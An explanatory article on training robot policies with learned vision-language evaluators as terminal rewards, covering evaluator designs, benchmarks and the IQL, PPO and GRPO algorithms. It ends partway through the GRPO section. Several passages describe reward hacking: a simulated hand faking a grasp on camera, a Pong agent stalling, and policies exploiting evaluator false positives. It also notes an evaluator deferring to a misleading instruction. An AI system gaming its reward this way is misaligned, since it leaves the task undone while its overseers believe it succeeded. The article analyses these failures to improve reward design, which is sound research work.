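# Learned evaluators as terminal rewards in embodied control

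## What does it mean to train a robot on a learned evaluator's score?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. Each attempt at a task receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's controller so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more common. Producing that number has long been a bottleneck in robotics. Nothing in a robot arm registers that a shirt has been folded, so an engineer has to write a formula that detects folding, or a person has to watch and score the attempt. Alternatively, a neural network can compare a recording of the attempt with the instruction and return a score. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that use large pretrained models to assess robot behaviour in this or a similar way.

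A network that does this job is an *evaluator*, though papers also call it a judge, critic, verifier or reward model. Its score has several uses. The most important here is as a *terminal reward*, which is the only reward in an attempt and is given after the last step.

### One episode in a kitchen

In *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in simulated household rooms. In one kitchen task, the agent has to pick up a white coffee cup next to a trophy, put it in the sink, turn the water on and then off, and pick up the cup again.

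The agent sees the room through its own camera. At each step the *policy*, the trained controller that maps observations and an instruction to actions, chooses one of twelve actions. Five make the agent walk, turn or tilt its view. The other seven manipulate objects (pick up, put, open, switch on and so on), and for these the policy must also choose one of 82 object types. An attempt can last up to 50 steps, and the full record of its images and actions is the *trajectory*.

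The evaluator then receives the trajectory and the instruction. In this system, it is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. It scores the trajectory with a whole number from 0 (no relevant progress) to 3 (task finished). It needs the whole trajectory because the last image shows little about whether the agent finished the task. For example, an agent could end up holding a cup near a sink whether it washed the cup or never touched the tap.

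The training program stores the trajectory and its score in an archive of past attempts, which Kim and colleagues had seeded with a few human demonstrations. An optimisation algorithm samples from the archive and adjusts the policy's parameters, roughly speaking, to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The updated policy then attempts a new instruction.

This last step creates a feedback loop in training. The scores change the policy, the changed policy produces different trajectories, and the evaluator has to score those. An evaluator that worked well on early attempts may later have to score attempts unlike any it scored before. Training an image classifier doesn't create this problem, because the photographs stay the same however badly the classifier does on them.

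In an early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained an evaluator on human comparisons between short clips of an agent's behaviour, while the agent trained on the evaluator's output. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they used only comparisons from the start, the evaluator captured part of the true goal and the agent pursued that part. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to an endless rally. Kim and colleagues instead keep their evaluator frozen, so only the policy changes during training.

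### Rewards, returns and errors

Write τ for the trajectory, ℓ for the instruction, F for the evaluator and T for the last step at which the agent acts. The terminal reward is then

r(T) = F(τ, ℓ), and r(t) = 0 for every earlier step t.

The algorithm is designed to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode. Most versions discount later rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step that passes. With a terminal reward, the return from the first step is therefore γ^(T−1) × F(τ, ℓ). Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.97, so a score of 3 adds about 1.7 to the return if the attempt took 20 steps and about 0.7 if it took 50. Discounting therefore favors quick success over slow success, even though the evaluator's scale doesn't measure speed.

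A *dense reward*, by contrast, is given at many or all steps, usually for progress, such as a little for reaching the cup and a little more for lifting it. It gives the algorithm more feedback to learn from, but it requires a judgment at each of those steps instead of one at the end. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), one reward for the whole episode has become the standard choice in many applications of reinforcement learning to robots.

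Some systems fall between the two definitions. In *π*0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues describe robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, and that learn from a success label on each episode. Their reward is 0 at the end of a success, a large negative number at the end of a failure, and −1 at every step before that. The rewards before the end are not zero, but they are the same whether the robot is doing well or badly, and all the information about the outcome still arrives at the end.

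We check an evaluator's scores by comparing them with the *oracle reward*, which is the true task outcome, read from the simulator's internal state or from some other trusted measurement. The evaluator's score is a *proxy reward*, which training optimises in place of the true outcome. A *false positive* is a failed attempt that the evaluator scores as a success, and a *false negative* is a successful attempt that it scores as a failure. Giving a 3 to the agent that never ran the tap is a false positive.

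A graded score needs a cut-off before its errors can be counted as false positives or false negatives. When Kim and colleagues count errors, they treat a 3 as "success" and anything lower as "failure", but they train on the raw score. A failed attempt that wrongly gets a 2 is therefore not counted as a false positive, even though it receives two thirds of the maximum reward.

### Why not just check whether the task is done?

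The program that draws a simulated kitchen also tracks every object's position and state, so a few lines of code can check whether the tap ran and where the cup went. This check takes almost no compute, but Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker* that it depends on exact object positions, which a physics engine reports and a real robot's perception can only estimate. In a real kitchen, the robot has camera images. Somebody could fit a flow sensor to the tap and a tag to the cup, but other tasks on Kim and colleagues' list, such as chilling an egg in the refrigerator or putting a knife in a pan on the stove, would each need their own sensors and code.

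Writing the reward code takes work even where the measurements exist. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper by Christiano and colleagues, describes how researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The formula worked, but the backflip was less elegant than one trained from a person comparing clips for under an hour.

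People can judge the robot's attempts instead, and for some purposes this is the best option. Amin and colleagues relied on human feedback about which episodes had succeeded, and training more than doubled the number of jobs their robots completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks. But the human work grows with the number of attempts. Christiano and colleagues considered direct human scoring impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they trained an evaluator. For the backflip, people made about 900 judgments, and the evaluator scored the rest of the policy's roughly 70 hours of simulated practice.

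A general-purpose evaluator is meant to cover more tasks, since it takes the instruction as an input. The user can move from cups to eggs by changing the instruction and keeping the same network. Wan and colleagues argue that this convenience has a drawback. They surveyed roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, from human judges to signals inside the policy itself, and found that the less effort verdicts take and the more frequent they are, the harder it is to establish how much can be inferred about the task from a high score. This pattern describes the literature as a whole, and individual systems may be exceptions, but it is a fair warning about evaluators whose main attraction is that they are easy to query.

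### Why a good average is not enough

How good does the evaluator have to be? That depends on what one does with the score. Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses:

| Use | Where the scored behaviour comes from | What the evaluator needs | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curation: picking recordings to train on | A fixed archive, recorded without regard to the score | Good average accuracy, with the two kinds of error counted separately | A false positive puts a failure into the training data |
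| Ranking: comparing policies or checkpoints | Policies that are not seeking a high score | Good average accuracy, and scores that match real success rates | The wrong version goes into service |
| Training reward | A policy that training pushes towards high scores | No type of failure that scores well and that training can find | The policy satisfies the evaluator and leaves the task undone |
| Runtime gating: allowing or blocking an action as the robot moves | A running policy, with milliseconds to decide | The same, and speed | Damaged hardware |

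The uses also differ in how fast the evaluator must be. Kim and colleagues' evaluator, which ran on the older model Gemini 1.5 Pro, took about 27 seconds per assessment. That is acceptable after an episode but too slow to stop an arm in mid-swing. The important difference, however, is between the first two rows and the last two.

Suppose an early policy makes 1,000 attempts at the cup task, of which 200 succeed and 800 fail. In five of the failures, the agent happens to face away from the tap when the water should be running, so the recording doesn't show that no water ran, and the evaluator gives full marks. It scores the other 995 attempts correctly, so its accuracy is 99.5 per cent.

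This is excellent for curation. The evaluator passes 205 recordings, and the five bad ones will barely affect a policy that imitates the whole set. If the same evaluator supplies the reward, however, the five dry-tap attempts earn as much as a real success, or more, because skipping the tap saves steps and discounting gives shorter episodes a higher return. The algorithm cannot distinguish these attempts from successes, so it makes whatever the agent did in them more likely. If after some rounds they account for 300 attempts in every 1,000, the evaluator's accuracy has dropped to 70 per cent, although its parameters have not changed. This is the beginning of *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without doing the intended task.

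Average accuracy is still useful. Lee and colleagues trained policies against evaluators of varying quality on three simulated manipulation tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between an evaluator's accuracy on held-out recordings and the performance of the resulting policy. But average accuracy doesn't measure whether the remaining errors fall on behaviour the policy will reach during training. In a robot experiment in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimised a policy against a frozen evaluator that separated successes from failures well overall. The policy got better at opening the requested drawer, but it also opened the wrong one more often.

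No neural network is likely to meet the requirement in the table's third row literally, because some input will always get an undeserved high score. Liang and colleagues give a more usable version, in which the fidelity an evaluator needs grows with the optimisation pressure on its score. To pick the better of two recordings, an evaluator only has to rank them correctly. Weeks of training give a policy far more opportunity to come across one of the evaluator's mistakes. The line between ranking and training is also less sharp than in the table, since picking the best of a thousand candidate actions is already a small search for high scores.

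The best-known example of such a search predates VLM evaluators. In the same 2017 post, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects, with people judging its behaviour from video clips. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen although the hand held nothing. The human judges could see little depth in a flat image, and the learned evaluator passed their mistake on to the policy. In ordinary attempts this probably matters little, because a hand that covers an object on screen is often about to hold it. But training found a position where the hand covers the object without holding it, which is much easier to reach than a working grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate how far the hand was from the object.

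## How does an evaluator turn an episode into a score?

The hand in front of the camera earned a high score because a flat image shows little depth. Other evaluators lose different information. Some use only the last image, some use eight images spread over the attempt, and one uses only a written summary. The information an evaluator leaves out is a good first clue to which failures it will score as successes.

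### Measuring similarity

The simplest design doesn't ask a question at all. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a long list of numbers, an *embedding*, and training on captioned images has made the embeddings of a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. If u is the embedding of the final frame and v the embedding of the instruction, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

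F(τ, ℓ) = u·v / (|u| |v|).

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. Each task needed only a one-sentence description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". These tasks suit the method because a single image shows whether the robot is in the pose, so it can reward every matching frame.

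This method doesn't suit the kitchen cup task, because the last frame doesn't show whether the tap ran. The score also depends more on what the picture contains than on what the agent did, so an agent that merely stands in front of the right objects may score quite well. *Revisiting the learning objectives of vision-language reward models* (2025) adds that CLIP performs poorly when a task's actions and physical dynamics differ from those in its training data.

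RoboCLIP embeds the whole video, so the order of events can affect the score. The original version, as Wan and colleagues describe it, compares the video with a video of one demonstration and returns the similarity once, at the end of the episode. Kim and colleagues compared the video with the text of the instruction instead. In both versions the score is a similarity, and no particular value means that the task is finished. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) describes how this leads to false positives, since a trajectory that does something unintended can lie close to the instruction in the embedding space. Kim and colleagues found that policies trained on CLIP or RoboCLIP scores did much worse than policies trained on their own evaluator.

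### Asking a VLM whether the robot succeeded

SuccessVQA (2023) framed evaluation as a yes-or-no question. A VLM classified an image or short clip as showing success or not, and a further step combined the clip verdicts into one for the episode. This gives the score a clear meaning, but the evaluator can miss an event that starts in one clip and ends in another.

Newer VLMs can take a whole video as input, and several methods use them *zero-shot*, without training on robot data. *TOPReward* (2026) asks a VLM whether the video shows the instruction completed. Its score is the logarithm of the probability the VLM assigns to "True" as the next word, so a more confident yes scores higher. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies the same idea to a 20-level scale and repeats each check eight times. On 500 pairs of robot videos, it picked the video showing more progress more often than two evaluators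 trained on robot data did.

The wording of a prompt can bias an evaluator's score. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin et al., 2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was "unfolding the shirt", and requested a reward for each moment. The model wrote a short program that rewarded any movement, measured by how many pixels changed between frames. The paper calls this confirmation bias and attributes it to fine-tuning on human feedback, which makes models reluctant to contradict a user. It doesn't test that explanation, but the pattern recurs in its experiments. With the instruction "put the fruit in the bowl", TOPReward gave high scores both to a robot that picked up a banana and to one that picked up an ice cream cone.

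When Memmel and colleagues paired their own videos with the wrong instructions, the zero-shot methods they compared with D&A couldn't reliably separate right pairs from wrong ones. A test in *TOPReward* seems to show the opposite. On 150 successful episodes, the average score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probabilities are about 19 and 0.6 per cent. But averages can differ this widely even when many individual judgements are wrong, and an instruction from an unrelated task is easier to rule out than a cone in place of a banana.

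### Training a VLM on robot videos

An evaluator can also learn from scored examples. Most large robot datasets consist of demonstrations by people or expert policies, so they contain many successes and few failures. Training on successes alone doesn't teach a network to give low scores.

Lee and colleagues turned successful videos into failure examples by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove is a success if that was the instruction, only partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot. Language models wrote the alternative instructions, and a VLM discarded any whose label didn't fit. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short, so that they end before the robot finishes. Finally, they got real failures by adding recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people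 score robot policies on tasks they choose themselves.

The scores run from 1 to 5:

- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement is unmet.
- 4: one minor requirement is missing.
- 5: everything is as the instruction demands.

In a simulation test, policies trained faster with learned progress scores than with a learned success label, so Lee and colleagues chose a progress scale. They then fine-tuned two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 scored episodes. The resulting evaluator, RoboReward, takes an episode's video and instruction as input and returns one number.

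The manufactured failures turned out to be essential. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score r̂ and the correct score r over N episodes:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|.

The smaller model's error was 0.845 points with the full training set, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without either kind of manufactured failure. On the RoboArena recordings alone, all three versions had an error of about 0.8. So the network learned to score one type of robot from that robot's real failures, but learned little from them about scoring other types.

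A relabelled success still shows a robot moving competently, whereas a policy in training fumbles, stalls and drops things. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) found that RoboReward often gave the highest score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, although the relabelling should have trained it to detect that kind of mismatch between video and instruction. This error harmed some of the policies trained with RoboReward.

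Their own evaluator, Robometer, gets more use out of real failures. In an expert demonstration it is easy to label progress: frame t of T counts as t/T. No such formula works for a robot that lifts a marker, drops it and then pushes it around the table. But it is still obvious that this attempt is worse than a success. Robometer therefore learns from comparisons as well as from progress labels, and its training minimises the sum of three losses:

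L = L(progress) + L(preference) + L(success).

The progress loss compares the network's estimate at each frame with t/T. The network outputs a probability distribution over ten intervals between 0 and 1, and the mean of that distribution is the progress score. The success loss trains a separate output that predicts whether the task is finished at each frame. For the preference loss, the network takes two videos and outputs a number z. Its estimated probability that the first video is better is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the loss is −log σ(z) if the first is better and −log(1 − σ(z)) if the second is.

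Robometer learns from three kinds of video pairs. Some show a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Others show attempts at two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction, and the mismatched video gets a progress label of zero throughout. The rest pair a demonstration with a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. The training data include more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. Robometer scores every frame, but a training program can use the last score as a terminal reward.

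To find out what the comparisons contribute, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. Robometer reached 0.31 with progress labels only, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons included failed attempts. Across the same three versions, the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos stayed close to 0.93. An evaluator can therefore track progress well in successful attempts and still be poor at recognising failed ones.

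Robometer uses eight frames per video, which can be too few to capture a brief event. Memmel and colleagues recorded a robot trying to press the enter key on a keyboard. The only sign of success is a small change on a screen, and the final frame doesn't show it. Robometer gave nearly the same score to a successful press and to an attempt that stopped just above the key, and RoboReward scored the failed attempt as a success.

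### ALVA's two queries

Kim and colleagues' evaluator, ALVA, relies on a VLM with no robot training, like the zero-shot methods. Unlike them, it splits the evaluation into two queries and uses the list of actions the agent executed.

Before the first query, a program tiles the frames of the attempt into one large picture and labels each frame with its time step. The VLM receives this picture along with the number of steps, the list of actions, the instruction and a request to describe what changed from frame to frame. It responds with a written summary, which for the cup task might state that the cup went from the agent's hand into the sink at one step and that water began to run at the next.

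The second query contains the summary, the instruction and the rating scale, but no images. The VLM outputs a score from 0 to 3, which is used as the terminal reward.

A long attempt has too many frames to fit in one picture, so ALVA divides the frames into segments, summarises each one separately and joins the summaries before the second query. Very short segments cut events in half. Accuracy fell with segments of more than 20 frames because the images had to shrink, which made the combined picture harder to interpret. Segments of 20 frames gave the most accurate scores, but Kim and colleagues used 10 when they trained policies, to save computation.

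ALVA accepts an answer only if it consists of a single whole number from 0 to 3. If the answer is invalid, such as "Score: 3", the program stores no reward for the attempt and skips the update. This is better than recording a zero, which would punish an attempt that may have succeeded. Skipping updates could still distort training if some kinds of attempt produce invalid answers more often than others, and Kim and colleagues don't report how often answers were invalid.

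An assessment with Gemini 1.5 Pro takes 26.6 seconds, of which the first query takes 25.0. At that rate, scoring 1,000 attempts one after another would take more than seven hours. Qwen2-VL-72B, the slowest of the five models Kim and colleagues timed, needed over 15 minutes per attempt. All five models date from 2024, so these results don't show how fast or accurate ALVA would be with a model from late 2026.

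### What the list of actions adds

Kim and colleagues collected about 500 trajectories in each of four types of room and compared ALVA's verdicts with the true outcomes, counting a 3 as "success". They then repeated the test with some of the inputs missing:

| Input to the first query | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video only | 45.3% |
| Video and time labels | 48.3% |
| Video and list of actions | 64.8% |
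| Video, time labels and list of actions | 71.5% |

Accuracy was below 50 per cent, and most of the errors were successes that received less than a 3.

The action list helps because two consecutive images show a change but not its cause. If a cup disappears from view, the agent may have put it down or tilted its camera. Turning on a tap may alter only a few pixels. When the list has "switch on" at that step, the VLM can check the image for that action's effect and justifiably accept faint evidence of it.

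Accepting such faint evidence could also cause false positives. ALVA's list names the actions but not the objects they acted on, so "pick up" appears whether the agent took the white cup or the mug beside it. ALVA therefore has to rely on the images alone to detect a *wrong-object failure*, in which the agent performs the right action on an object the instruction didn't name. A listed action may also have had no effect. A real gripper can close on empty air, and the robot's log would still contain a grasp. This problem is milder in Kim and colleagues' simulator than it would be on hardware, partly because they modified the simulator to keep held objects always visible.

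Training adds a further problem because the policy chooses the actions and so produces part of the evidence that determines its reward. A policy could in principle learn to perform "put, switch on, switch off, pick up" in the right order, whatever the objects. Kim and colleagues didn't look for this behaviour, and the images may well be enough to prevent it. But there is some reason to doubt that VLMs check actions against images carefully. *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark built from simple grid worlds, starts from the observation that VLM judges often fail to track how each action changes the scene.

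Kim and colleagues didn't compare ALVA with a single query, so their results can't show whether separating the description from the score helps. Memmel and colleagues' evaluator, D&A, provides better evidence. Like ALVA, it describes the episode before scoring it, but its description query omits the instruction so that the VLM can't describe what it has been told to expect. ALVA includes the instruction in its first query, which leaves it open to confirmation bias, although its errors in the household tests were mostly in the opposite direction from what that bias would produce.

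Memmel and colleagues added the parts of D&A one at a time, using Gemini 3.7 Flash and the same kind of ranking test as for Robometer. A single query reached a τ of 0.486. Asking the VLM to spell out what success would look like before scoring raised this to 0.561. τ then fell to 0.457 when they added a separate first query in which the VLM described the episode without the instruction, because it left out objects that mattered or named them in ways that the second query couldn't match to the task. Memmel and colleagues solved this by first asking the VLM to list all the objects in the scene, relevant or not, and including that list in the describing query, which raised τ to 0.626.

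Splitting the work is not in itself an improvement, because the second query can't recover anything the description omits. Some things are hard to put into words, such as the exact distances and spatial relations that Memmel and colleagues mention. These often determine whether a part fits or a cup stands safely on a shelf.

### How accurate are current evaluators?

The most widely used test is RoboRewardBench, which Lee and colleagues published with their evaluator, RoboReward. It contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, with human-checked scores from 1 to 5. In January 2026, the larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.665 points, slightly lower than GPT-5 mini's 0.691.

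By October 2026 two models had clearly overtaken it. *FLORA* (Leng, Man et al., 2026) presents a set of models that NVIDIA uses to label its robot data. Its evaluator, Flora-Rewarder, is a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B. It produces a continuous reward by averaging the five possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. *FLORA* compares Flora-Rewarder with general-purpose models and with the published results of other specialised evaluators. The ranking test in the last column uses 567 attempts from settings that were not in Robometer's training data.

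| Evaluator | Trained on robot data for scoring? | Average error on RoboRewardBench, in points | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | Yes | 0.400 | 0.720 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 0.554 | 0.823 |
| RoboReward | Yes | 0.665 | 0.470 |
| Kimi K3 | No | 0.682 | 0.635 |
| Robometer | Yes | 0.750 | 0.655 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.780 | 0.642 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 0.833 | 0.633 |
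| Claude Opus 5 | No | 0.882 | 0.631 |

The evaluators come in a different order in each column. RoboReward is third by average error and last by ranking, and GPT-6 Astra ranks attempts best although its scores are further from the human ones than Flora-Rewarder's. Flora-Rewarder has the lowest average error, which Leng and colleagues attribute to partly completed tasks. In one example, a robot that should have knocked a bottle off a table only toppled it. Flora-Rewarder gave the correct score of 3, while GPT-6 Astra gave a 1. Scoring too harshly in this way is a fairly minor fault in a terminal reward, because it withholds credit for a good start but doesn't present a failure as a success.

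Error also varies widely between robots. The larger RoboReward model's error was 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot, more than twice its overall average. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 on one group of recordings to 1.366 on another. Someone training a new robot in a new room therefore can't use the overall average as an estimate of the error there.

It is also unclear how much a careful procedure still adds to a strong model. On Memmel and colleagues' own set of 54 difficult recordings, D&A with the fairly cheap Gemini 3 Flash reached a τ of 0.67, against 0.56 for Robometer and 0.44 for a single query to the same model. The gain was smaller with GPT-6 Astra. On the Robometer ranking test, D&A with GPT-6 Astra scored 0.714, whereas Leng and colleagues got 0.823 from the same model by asking for a score directly. These results suggest that the best models need less help, but they don't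 prove that the description has become useless, because the two groups used different prompts and may have sampled frames differently.

Current models are much weaker at detecting what went wrong during an episode. Leng and colleagues had people label each half-second step of 40 episodes with two-armed robots as normal, suboptimal or failed. GPT-6 Astra found none of the failed steps, and no general-purpose model found more than 11.7 per cent. Flora-Rewarder found 53.3 per cent, but also marked about 11 per cent of the normal steps as failures. The benchmark is internal to the company that trained Flora-Rewarder, which may have given that model an advantage, but that wouldn't explain why the other models did so badly.

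A second benchmark, *RoboGrade* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It tests whether a model can grade the quality of an execution as well as its outcome. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly classified more than 93 per cent of the clips in which the robot did no harm or needed no second try, but 34.1 per cent of those with severe harm or with three or more retries. Such a model could therefore give nearly the same terminal reward to a robot that puts a plate on the rack without damage and to one that chips it on the way.

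### The same attempt in different words

A good evaluator should give the same attempt the same score however the instruction is phrased. For example, "put the cup in the sink" and "the cup should end up in the sink" describe the same task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon et al., 2026) tested this on 2,390 real-robot trajectories with 21,673 paraphrases, about nine per trajectory. Some paraphrases replaced individual words, some changed the sentence structure, and some switched between describing an action and describing its goal.

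Both proprietary and open VLMs often changed their scores in response to rewording, and sometimes rewording alone changed the verdict from failure to success or the reverse. Scores became less stable as the paraphrases moved further from the original. Using larger models or having them reason before answering did not reliably solve the problem. Evaluators trained on scored robot trajectories were much more stable, which is a reason to fine-tune that the accuracy figures don't show.

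If an evaluator's score depends on how the instruction is worded, the effect on training depends on whether the policy practises with one wording or many. With only one, an unlucky wording can cause the same scoring error in every episode, and more practice won't average it out. Using many wordings means that identical behaviour earns different rewards, which adds noise but doesn't favour any particular mistake. Kim and colleagues didn't test paraphrases or repeated queries, so ALVA's 71.5 per cent accuracy applies to one wording of each of their 40 tasks.

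## How can one score at the end of an episode improve a policy?

An evaluator such as ALVA returns one number for an attempt of up to 50 actions. Suppose an agent gets a 3 for washing a cup. Turning on the tap was essential, walking past the fridge wasted time, and putting the cup on the wrong counter was a mistake that the agent later corrected. The score doesn't distinguish between these actions. Working out which ones deserve the credit is called the *credit assignment problem*.

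After each attempt, the crudest method makes every action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the return. This eventually favours the useful actions, because they occur more often in attempts that score well, but it takes a great many attempts. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, explain that the noise in these updates grows with the length of the episode, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of earlier and later actions.

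It helps to compare the return with what the policy normally gets. A final score of 2 is good news in a situation that usually leads to a 0, and bad news in one that usually leads to a 3. Let V(s) be the average return from situation s, and Q(s, a) the average return if the agent takes action a there. The difference is the *advantage* of the action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If an action's advantage is positive, the action should become more likely. The true advantages are unknown, and the algorithms below differ mainly in how they estimate them from final scores.

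### Implicit Q-learning, with ALVA's settings

Kim and colleagues trained their household agents with implicit Q-learning (IQL). Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed it to learn from an archive of recorded behaviour. One network estimates Q, another estimates V, and a third is the policy. The two estimates improve by minimising these losses, averaged over steps from the archive:

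L(Q) = (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

L(V) = w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

Here s′ is the situation that follows the action, and w is a weight explained below.

In a 50-step attempt that scores 3, no situation follows the last action, so its Q moves towards the score. The action before it earned no reward, so its Q moves towards 0.97 times the V of the situation it led to. Repeated updates carry the score back through the episode, reducing it by 3 per cent at each step. If every attempt that passed through these situations ended with a score of 3 at step 50, the value would be about 1.40 at step 25 and 3 × 0.97⁴⁹, or about 0.67, at the first step.

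In practice, the same situation leads to a 3 in some attempts and a 0 in others, and this variation helps distinguish useful actions from useless ones. Attempts often score well after the agent turns on the tap, so that action's Q is above average. Walking past the fridge leaves the agent in a situation about as promising as the last one, but a step later.

The weight w depends on a setting κ, called the *expectile*. It equals κ when Q is above V, and 1 − κ when Q is below V. Kim and colleagues set κ to 0.5, which treats both cases alike and makes V a plain average. As κ gets close to 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the archive. Suppose the archive contains ten different actions from one situation, and nine led to a 0 and one to a 3. Without discounting, V is 0.3 when κ is 0.5, and 1.5 when κ is 0.9.

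IQL's main advantage comes from its high settings, which let it combine the good beginning of one failed attempt with the good ending of another. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods which only value the archive's average behaviour do very poorly where such combinations are necessary. Kim and colleagues' setting gives up most of this ability, but they probably lose less than someone with a fixed archive would, because new attempts by the improving policy keep raising the average. A plain average also has an advantage when scores can be wrong. If the single 3 in the example is a false positive, it inflates V much less than it would with a high setting.

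The policy then imitates the archive selectively. Training maximises the average of

exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))) × log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. Kim and colleagues set β to 5. An action with average value gets a weight of 1, an action half a point better gets about 12, and an action half a point worse gets about 0.08. They also list a clipping range of 0 to 100, which presumably applies to this weight. If so, an advantage of 0.92 points is enough to reach the maximum, and on a scale from 0 to 3 that isn't much.

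Because the weight is never negative, IQL imitates bad actions less but doesn't push the policy away from them. It also never uses the Q network's predictions for actions that aren't in the archive. Those predictions can be badly wrong, and an algorithm that searches for the highest one will tend to find overestimates, much as a policy can find behavior that an evaluator scores too highly.

The archive also lets the algorithm reuse each score in many updates, so the evaluator has to score each attempt only once. This helps when assessments are as slow as ALVA's.

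### PPO and the value network

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The current policy collects a batch of attempts, PPO updates the policy in several passes over that batch, and the updated policy collects the next one. Luo and colleagues trained their drawer-opening policies with PPO.

PPO trains a value network alongside the policy to predict the return from each situation. The change in this prediction from one step to the next shows whether things went better or worse than expected:

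δ(t) = r(t) + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t)).

With a terminal reward, every δ before the last is the change in the predicted score, apart from the small discount. Suppose a robot gets a final reward of 1 for opening a drawer, and the value network predicts 0.3 at the start, 0.3 when the arm is near the handle, 0.7 once the gripper holds it, and 0.6 after a slight slip. Without discounting, the four values of δ are 0, +0.4, −0.1 and +0.4. Each step therefore gets a separate learning signal from the single reward, and these signals add up to 0.7, the final reward minus the first prediction.

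The advantage estimate from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues combines these values:

A(t) = δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …

With λ at 1, the sum reduces to the actual discounted return minus the prediction V(s(t)). This estimate is right on average even if the value network is poor, but it is noisy. With λ at 0, the sum includes only the next change. That estimate is much less noisy, but it is wrong whenever the value network is wrong.

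Luo and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95, and their policy makes 75 decisions per episode, each covering four movements. The discount has little effect, since a terminal reward keeps about 93 per cent of its value at the first decision. But (γλ)⁷⁴ is only about 0.02, so the final surprise has almost no direct effect on the first decision. Early decisions get their credit almost entirely from the value network's predictions. The network learns these predictions from the same scores, so an evaluator's errors can also spread through the episode. If opening the wrong drawer usually scores well, the predicted return may rise as soon as the gripper moves towards it.

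PPO also limits how far one batch can change the policy. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a good action gains nothing more from this batch once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result is 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. The limit also keeps one false positive from changing the policy much. It offers less protection against an error that recurs in batch after batch, because the small changes add up.

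### GRPO and comparison within a group

A value network can be as large as the policy and hard to train when the only reward comes at the end. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, does without one. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

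A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / standard deviation.

Every action in attempt i gets this same advantage. The table shows the results for some groups of four attempts scored on ALVA's scale.

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 1 | 1.63, −0.82, −0.82, 0 |
| 3, 3, 0, 1 | 0.96, 0.96, −1.35, −0.58 |
| 2, 2, 2, 3 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

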